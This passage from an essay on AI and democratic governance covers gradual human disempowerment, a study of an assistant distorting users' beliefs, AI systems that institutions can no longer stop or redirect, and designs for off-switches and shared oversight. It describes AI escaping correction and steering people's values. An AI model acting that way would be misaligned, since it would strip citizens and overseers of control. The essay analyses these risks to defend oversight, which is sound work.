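Unusually, the draft also offers a remedy and reports a result. When fake ads using the faces of public figures spread in Taiwan in 2024, the government convened 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms, and software combined their proposals the same day. Parliament made platforms liable for such ads, and within a year the number of ads had fallen by 94%. The law may account for most of the drop, but the exercise shows AI helping citizens tell a government what they want.

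### Would a few people stay in charge?

One of the main objections to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that AI advisers that really served their users could solve many of the oversight problems it describes. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, argues this in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In the Robodebt case, a claimant's own agent could have explained the letter, found the income averaging and drafted an appeal within minutes. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be a very good idea, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

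The claimant's agent would help the claimant even if it did nothing about the wider trend. But 400,000 such appeals would congest the tribunal, and each might cancel only one debt. An adviser also informs its user but may not give them any leverage. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that ordinary competition would drive people to give up control even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them. A firm's owner may know exactly where the competition is heading and still be unable to leave it.

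Davidson's main objection is that people will still own the AI. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own capital, and governments can tax it. Perhaps a few dozen people head the leading states and companies, and they could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, then agree among themselves to prevent it. Davidson therefore expects the process to end with a few people in charge. He guesses that a future in which developers solve alignment but everybody still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

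Defenders of the argument answer that someone can hold formal power without real power. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how much is collected or how it is spent. An AI system may also be aligned with an institution and its targets instead of with the person at the top, who can end up signing what the institution produces. Mowshowitz adds that owners who insist on directing their AI will lose to those who let it act alone. The royal example is a weaker case of gradual, unnoticed loss of power than it first appears, because one English king was beheaded and another was driven out. Davidson also reasonably asks why the heads of government and industry would fail to see the problem and change the systems' goals while they still could.

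On balance, the objection weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It does much less to weaken the claim that ordinary citizens would, because Davidson accepts that a state that no longer needs their labour has less reason to serve them, and that elites might let this happen without anyone plotting a coup.

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback towards more AI and leaves out society's response. Historically, people have organised, gone on strike, changed their minds and elected opponents of the changes they faced. He expects serious conflict well before AI could take over the functions of a state, and thinks that the mere expectation of powerful AI might cause it, as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Robodebt partly supports him, because its victims organised and won. But they needed more than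 three years to defeat a simple rule, in a country with independent courts and a government that still needed their votes. Jedlička's alternative relies on historical analogies and is no better supported by measurement than the scenario he criticises, but it is a good reason to doubt claims that the outcome is inevitable.

Davidson also suggests leaving the problem until later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them. That would be good advice if the process gave clear signals and the steps were easy to reverse. But detection rates among experienced Polish doctors fell within months, and researchers found the decline because they had designed a study to look for it.

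### Attempts at measurement

Nobody can yet reliably recognise gradual disempowerment or say how far it has gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the idea still lacks a formal framework to define it, even within the armed forces, where the chain of command is written down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a partial definition, in which permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The paper represents influence as a number from 0 to 1 but does not specify how it is shared among people or which decisions they can still contest, so a dictatorship and a democracy could get the same score.

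The largest set of real data concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over the period, and users tended to rate them above other conversations. The study does not treat deference as harmful in itself. It connects its findings to *Gradual Disempowerment* through competition. Teams of people and AI may outperform people working alone, and if the AI steers those teams' decisions away from what people value, a growing share of important work will be affected. This connection is a hypothesis, and the data, which come from private conversations mostly outside offices, do not measure whether governments respond less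 to citizens.

Sahoo's paper on policy myopia gives the most specific dates for this process. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow, hidden risks. Sahoo imagines governments around 2049 using AI that can do any intellectual work. In this scenario, the AI pushes dramatic problems to the top of the agenda, emergencies use up the money and experts needed for prevention, and officials come to depend on the AI. Eventually, they also lose the ability to update the values built into it.

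The model behind this is short. An institution's capacity to question its AI, *C*, changes each year according to

*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − δ*D* − α)

where *D* is the share of decisions it delegates, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α is a further loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything and never practises then loses 17% of its capacity a year, and has about 6% left after fifteen years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 with other values, and reports that milder reforms only delay it.

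The dates in Sahoo's paper deserve no weight in planning. Its equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never rise. The paper presents the decline as robust because it occurs whichever values one chooses, but the equation assumes the decline, and the dates follow from the rates that Sahoo picked. Some of the studies behind those rates measured losses per month, which the paper uses as losses per year. The one historical test is worse. The paper says that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and that this was a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was roughly 5% of the total.

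Two of Sahoo's practical ideas are still useful despite this. One is to reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, even where AI would decide faster, because officials who never deliberate forget how. The other is a list of things an agency could count, such as how long its prevention experts stay in their jobs and how often officials challenge the AI's recommendations. Challenges may become less frequent because officials have stopped paying attention or because the AI has stopped making mistakes. The benefits agency could find out which by slipping a few deliberately wrong proposals into each official's 500 daily cases, withholding payment on them, and publishing the share of them that officials catch.

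## What democracy loses when a system cannot be redirected

Suppose voters learn that the benefits agency's AI treats single parents unfairly. They elect a party that promises to change it. The party takes office and passes the law it promised, and the AI goes on deciding claims exactly as before, because nobody is able to change it. No one has rigged the election, and officials are doing their best to carry out the law. The case for saying that democracy has failed all the same runs as follows:

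1. In a democracy, citizens can change what the state does in their name.
2. They do this through institutions. Voters choose representatives, who instruct ministers, who instruct officials.
3. If no institution can stop or redirect an AI system, none can carry out an instruction to change what the system does.
4. Citizens therefore cannot change the decisions that the system makes.
5. Elections may still be free and fair, but they change nothing in the field that the system governs.

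The third step is true by definition, so a critic has to dispute the first or the second. The conclusion is limited to the system's own field, so democracy loses very little if the system only schedules refuse collection. The argument applies best to systems that act for the state, as the benefits AI does. Agents released by a criminal gang do not act in the citizens' name, and a country that cannot stop them has suffered something more like an invasion.

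### Dahl's five criteria

The first step draws on a common understanding of democracy, which the American political scientist Robert Dahl set out with unusual care. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, imagines writing a constitution for an association whose members consider each other equally qualified to govern it. He concludes that it must meet five criteria:

- *Effective participation*: before the association adopts a policy, all members have an equal chance to make their views known.
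- *Voting equality*: every member can vote, and all votes count equally.
- *Enlightened understanding*: members can learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences.
- *Control of the agenda*: only the members decide which matters come up for decision, and how.
- *Inclusion*: all or nearly all adult residents have these rights.

To show why the fourth criterion is necessary, Dahl describes a constitution that meets the first three but lets members vote only on proposals from an executive committee restricted to the largest property owners. The committee never has to win a vote because it can block any proposal it opposes before members vote on it.

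When nobody can redirect an AI system, parliament can still put benefits on its agenda, debate them and vote to change them, but the vote has no effect. This violates another part of the same criterion, that policies are "always open to change" by the members. Dahl's committee, by contrast, prevents members from voting at all. The failure under the AI system is easier to notice but harder to repair, since there is no committee to abolish.

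Dahl thought that no state had ever fully met his criteria for democracy and that none was likely to, so a system that cannot be redirected makes a country less democratic without ending its democracy. The loss depends on how much control citizens had before. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) holds that they had very little. It argues that democratic states work as intended when they fail to hold economic power to account, and that it is "simply delusional" to expect them to keep autonomous AI in check. If that is right, voters have little to lose. But public pressure has stopped a government algorithm before. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) recounts that in 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and that it marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. A public outcry led ministers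 to abandon it and return to teachers' assessments four days after the A-level results came out in England.

### Where the chain of delegation breaks

Angry pupils could stop the grading algorithm because each person in a chain of delegation could still instruct the next. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) describes parliamentary democracy as such a chain, in which people hand power down and those who receive it answer to those who gave it. A later book with the same title, edited by Strøm, Wolfgang Müller and Torbjörn Bergman, follows the chain through four stages in 17 West European countries, and an agency that hands its decisions to AI adds a fifth stage.

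| Who delegates | To whom | How they take the power back |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Members of parliament | They elect somebody else |
| Parliament | Prime minister and cabinet | It votes them out |
| Cabinet | Individual ministers | The prime minister dismisses them |
| Ministers | Civil servants | They issue new instructions or replace people |
| Civil servants | AI system | They change it or switch it off |

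In the example of the single parents, the first four stages work. Voters dismiss the government, the new minister gives clear instructions, and civil servants accept them. But the civil servants cannot make the system follow those instructions, so the payments would stay the same even if Parliament dismissed several ministers in a row.

Strøm also finds that parliamentary systems are better at choosing suitable people than at controlling them once they have power. A politician usually spends years in a party before becoming a minister, which gives colleagues time to learn a good deal about them. Testing an AI system before buying it is a similar kind of screening. But it doesn't help if the system behaves well for two years and then badly, or if it keeps doing what one parliament wanted after the next parliament wants something different.

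Parliamentary control can also fail because parliament never learns of the decision. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that no national legislature has ever reviewed a decision to authorise an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon acted. It proposes a 72-hour notification rule and examines whether six democratic oversight bodies could adopt it. At most one of them could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often also keep particular ongoing operations from them. A notice would at least let a committee ask whether anyone could call the weapon off, though it would not give the legislature the power to stop it.

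### Domination and "algocracy"

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to object to the AI that administers benefits even if it never treats anyone badly. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if no one ever does. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because tomorrow's treatment depends on the master's mood. A claimant who is always paid on time by a system that nobody can correct is in a somewhat similar position.

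Pettit holds that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share control over it equally. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this view to an imagined AI authority far more capable than any human institution. Reformers normally respond to domination by changing the institution, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost argues that this fails when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, and that Pettit's theory offers no remedy because he developed it for a world where rulers and ruled have similar minds.

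Pettit's idea of domination may not apply to software. He holds that only agents with a will, such as people and organisations, can dominate, so a drought can ruin a farmer without dominating him. If an AI system that nobody commands is more like the drought, the people it harms are unlucky but still free in Pettit's sense. This argument is much weaker for the benefits agency than for escaped software, since the agency installed the system and gives it the state's authority. Pettit suggests asking whether people who lose out from a public decision can put it down to tough luck. A claimant can do so if voters had the power to change the rule and chose to keep it, but has much less reason to accept the result if nobody had that power.

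A related worry is that algorithms limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. Danaher raises it in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government organised around algorithms, and explicitly not machines seizing power. He models his argument on David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. Suppose that some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and that some people are better than the rest at identifying the better ones. Anyone who thinks good outcomes make a government legitimate then has trouble explaining why those people shouldn't rule. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place. He considers both resisting and accommodating such systems, and doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

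An algocracy can still be under human control. The benefits agency might be able to switch off its AI and still not know why it refused anyone's claim. But officials need to understand the system before they can redirect it, and whether disclosure would help them depends on why nobody understands it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. Its developer kept the method secret as a commercial asset. Rost points out that COMPAS was a fairly simple statistical model, so disclosure would have solved the problem. The court did not obtain disclosure and only required a warning to judges about the tool's limits. Disclosure would not help with a system whose reasoning people could read in full and still not follow.

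### Who answers for an act that nobody could have stopped?

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that rule by algorithm becomes "governance by no one" when it lacks reasons, an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration. The missing author is an old problem in the ethics of computing. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in machines that learn. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can foresee and control it. If a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory, its makers and operators may be unable to foresee or control what it does. Blaming them would then be unfair, but there is nobody else to blame.

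Nobody can be at fault for failing to stop what they had no means of stopping, but they may still be at fault for an earlier decision. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is responsible for the crash because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, someone chose to install the benefits AI, someone let the last experienced caseworkers leave, and someone signed a contract that gave the agency no way to change the settings. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) treats responsibility for AI agents as shared between users and developers. That suits a case with a few identifiable decisions, but it works badly when control was lost over fifteen years through the reasonable actions of dozens of people, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit et al. describe.

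By convention, a British minister answers to Parliament for the whole department, including mistakes the minister knew nothing about. A resignation gives the public somebody to hold responsible, and the threat of another usually makes the next minister try harder to prevent a repeat. The threat achieves nothing when no minister can prevent one. For this reason, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024) that blaming individuals is no substitute for control. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social work there remained automated and social workers did not regain their old skills.

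### Democracies already bind themselves

Democracies deliberately put some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. Article 79 of Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity or democracy. Members of the European Union must apply some laws their own parliaments would have rejected. Many countries do not let elected politicians set interest rates. A critic of the five-step argument can fairly ask why an AI system that nobody can redirect is any worse.

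In each of these cases, citizens still have a lawful way to reverse the decision. British voters chose to leave the European Union in 2016, and the country left in January 2020. The Bank of England sets interest rates independently, but under the Bank of England Act 1998 the Treasury may give it orders in "extreme economic circumstances". Such an order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days, and after three months in any case. Even the German constitution expires, under one of its own articles, if the German people freely adopt a new one.

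Parliaments can use these routes because they can tell how the institution is doing. According to Rost, legislators supervise a central bank by checking whether inflation is on target, questioning the governor and appointing a different one. These checks are independent, so legislators can still question and replace the leaders of a bank that explains itself poorly. Rost expects the checks to fail together if an institution is far more capable than its overseers, because they all rely on the overseers' ability to judge its performance.

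A lawful route to change is not enough to answer the critic. Parliament has the legal right to change the benefits AI but is unable to do so, and some constitutions are very hard to amend. The United States last amended its constitution in 1992, with a text that Congress had proposed in 1789. The more important difference between a constitution and a system that runs itself is that a constitution works only through people. If judges, officials and soldiers all stopped applying an outdated clause, it would immediately cease to have any effect. A constitution binds later generations only while they cooperate, whereas a system that runs itself does not need their cooperation.

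Democracies also do things that nobody can undo, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir, but that is a single decision. The benefits AI makes thousands of new decisions a day, some about people who were children when parliament approved it. Approval by referendum would change little. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. Few democrats go that far, but most would agree that no generation should pass a law that later ones cannot repeal.

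The objection does require a change to the first step. Citizens need some lawful procedure for change that they could actually complete, but it need not let them change everything at once or by a bare majority.

### If the system governed well

A system that nobody can redirect might still administer benefits better than any government has. Whether that would justify its power depends on what makes power legitimate. Danaher distinguishes people who judge legitimacy only by results from people who judge it by procedure, such as whether those affected can understand a decision and contribute to it. He favours a mixture, because results alone could justify mistreating witnesses to get at the truth, and procedure alone could justify a decision that everyone knew would end badly.

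Even someone who cares only about results should be reluctant to accept a system that nobody can correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system does 5 million a year better than human officials, but each year has a 2% chance of going wrong and losing 50 million a year instead. If officials can repair it within a year, the expected gain over twenty years is 78 million. If nobody can repair it, the losses continue every year after it fails, and the expected result is a loss of 104 million. The system is equally reliable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether it can be corrected. Karl Popper defended democracy on similar grounds. He thought its main merit was that people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and he did not claim that it picks good ones.

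The calculation would change if the system were certain never to go wrong. Rost calls the argument from good results the best case for AI government, but argues that people can know a system governs well only if they have measures of success that do not depend on it. A very capable system could influence those measures, and it might be the only one able to tell whether they still captured what people cared about. Rost also expects success in one area to lead to handovers in others, so that a parliament that sees the benefits system running smoothly will hand over housing next, by a fully democratic vote.

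People who value self-rule for its own sake would object even to a perfect system. Dahl, replying to the ancient claim that the wise should govern, accepts that governments need experts but says they should be "on tap, not on top". A patient can rely on a doctor's diagnosis and still decide whether to have the operation. Most public decisions also require people to weigh one good against another, such as the incomes of pensioners against those of the young people who support them, and no science can determine how much of one to give up for the other.

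Dahl's other argument, that power corrupts, applies less easily to software, which has no relatives to promote and may not seek money. Software may even meet the standard of knowledge that Dahl thought no group of people could meet. But he also asked how anyone would dismiss guardians who became abusive, and nobody could dismiss a system that institutions cannot stop or redirect. The two camps therefore disagree only about a system that people know is faultless and will remain so. Since nobody is ever likely to know that, both camps have reason to insist on a way to change the system.

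### Who should hold the switch

Giving someone the ability to stop an AI system also gives that person power. A head of government who alone controls the off switch can use it within minutes, including on the wrong target. In January 2011, as crowds demanded Hosni Mubarak's resignation, his government cut Egypt off from the internet for about five days. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and a California court later found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. Giving a ruler sole control of the switch also doesn't protect against an AI system loyal to that ruler.

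Requiring several people to agree makes misuse harder and delay likelier. Suppose that a minister, a judge and the head of an independent regulator each hold a key. In a real emergency, each has a 90% chance of being available and willing in time. In any given year, each has a 5% chance of wanting to misuse the switch. If they act independently, the number of keys required has these effects:

| Keys needed | Chance of stopping the system in a real emergency | Yearly chance of misuse |
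|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | about 0.01% |

Requiring two keys out of three seems a good compromise, and it also means that no single person can block a shutdown, but the figures hold only if the keyholders decide independently. If the minister appoints the other two, they may agree to whatever the minister wants, and the chance of misuse rises back towards 5%. All three may also be relying on the same briefing from the same supplier.

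Judges are used to deciding against the government, and they can act quickly. An American federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order normally lapses within 14 days. But judges who hear only the government's account tend to accept it. From 1979 to 2012, the secret court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents in the United States rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. That count understates the court's influence, because the government sometimes withdrew or amended requests that looked likely to fail. A judge faced with a technical emergency on a Sunday night would probably approve the government's request too. Judicial approval is a stronger safeguard a few days later, when the operator can argue back.

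The oldest device is automatic expiry. In an emergency, the Roman republic could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months, to preserve the constitution, not to alter it. Cincinnatus, in 458 BC, reportedly dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. It helped that the consul who named a dictator normally chose somebody else, so he did not gain the power by declaring an emergency. The limit depended on Romans enforcing it, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Rost cites John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who argue that modern emergency powers that follow the Roman pattern have stronger means of handing over authority than of getting it back.

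An expiry date on emergency powers is a weak limit if the person who benefits from them can extend it. Under the American National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. For more than four decades, presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger limit. The executive could act alone for a week or two. After that, parliament would have to approve the emergency every two months, first by a simple majority, then by 60%, 70% and finally 80%, so it would become harder to extend over time.

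A stop power could combine these methods. Either a senior official or the head of a body that the government does not control could order a shutdown for a few days. A judge would then have to confirm it after hearing the operator, and parliament would have to renew it by growing majorities. Britain's NC12, by contrast, requires no vote and sets no end date. Because the required majority would keep growing, a fifth of parliament could eventually force even a dangerous system back on, so a court should be able to keep it off in the most serious cases.

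Redirecting a system should require more people's consent than stopping it. Someone who can only stop an AI that administers benefits can cause a crisis, but everybody will notice it, whereas someone who can redirect the AI can quietly have it investigate the opposition's supporters. Restarting a system with new instructions should require the same consent as redirecting it. Some software, like Knight Capital's, acts so fast that only an automatic limit could stop it in time. In those cases, the question of who decides has to be settled when the limit is set.

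### What the current proposals offer

Bogiatzis-Gibbons would give at least the supervision of the state's AI to a separate branch of government. The idea comes from Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Republic of China, who wanted a "control" power alongside the usual branches to supervise officials. Under what Bogiatzis-Gibbons calls "weak" democratic control, the state may use AI only openly, under valid laws, and under the supervision of an authority independent of the executive. Under "strong" control, citizens also decide, through bodies such as citizens' assemblies, whether AI should be used at all in a field like child protection. A supervisory branch would be an obvious choice to hold one of the keys. It would need its own technical staff so that it didn't have to rely on the people it supervises.

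Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to divide authority the way the American constitution does. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. The label describes what the systems do and does not imply that software is a person. Communities could veto the use of AI in their area, and people could override it where the stakes are high. An AI system's authority to decide would lapse unless somebody renewed it. Independent central bodies could demand evidence and impose penalties, and AI would be barred from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing.

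The clause on lapsing authority is the most useful of these ideas here because it reverses the default. The benefits AI would stop unless its supporters won a vote to keep it. This works only while the agency could manage without the AI. A parliament with no alternative will renew the AI's authority every time and eventually stop debating it. The plan is vaguer about emergencies. It lists kill switches among the state's checks on AI and suggests that review boards could revoke emergency uses, but it does not specify who would use the switches, and it leaves the design of accountability to later work. The comparison with Madison's constitution is also strained, because Congress and the president check each other by lawful means, while the examples of AI checking the state include harms such as outpacing regulation and spreading misinformation.

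*Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) treats algorithms as institutions because they set rules within which people act. An AI agent is then both an institution and an actor, since it makes rules and operates under them. The usual response to fast agents is more software to register, license and monitor them, but Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça fear that each added layer leaves people less room to decide. They want humans to lead the audits and to define and record every agent's objectives, so that someone can trace an action back to a person.

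Recorded objectives would help considerably with the responsibility gap. The warning against automated controllers goes too far if it rules out a limit that takes effect within a second, because Almeida and colleagues accept that agents act faster than people can supervise them. People would still make the important judgement, since they can choose the limit, publish it and change it later. Almeida and colleagues also prefer many local centres of authority to one hierarchy. Like the federal plan, their plan spreads oversight widely but does not identify anyone who could stop an agent that had gone wrong.

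The Democracy Levels framework is the most exact of the proposals about who has the last word. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, use it to measure how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process, such as a panel of citizens chosen by lot. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people:

- At level 0, the company writes the rules alone.
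- At level 1, a panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes.
- At level 2, the panel writes the actual rules, and the company can amend or veto them only by a procedure or on grounds fixed in advance.
- At level 3, the panel's rules are binding if they are feasible.
- At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, for instance when a new model is due for release.
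- At level 5, a system of democratic bodies also decides when and how such processes take place.

Anthropic once asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose principles for an AI model. It trained a research model on the results and used one of the principles for a model it released. This example is about level 1.

Level 4 is relevant to the switch because reviews start automatically, so no minister can prevent them. A panel needs days or weeks to hear evidence, so it could not handle the emergency itself, but it could decide beforehand what should trigger a shutdown and afterwards whether the system should be turned back on. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving to higher levels before the process is good enough, since a poorly informed panel could bind everyone to a bad decision.

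They also require that the authority be able to bind itself, legally or technically, to carry out the panel's decisions. A company or ministry that cannot redirect its own system fails this requirement at every level from 2 upwards, even if it sincerely promises to obey. It does not really fit level 0 either, because at that level somebody makes the decisions.
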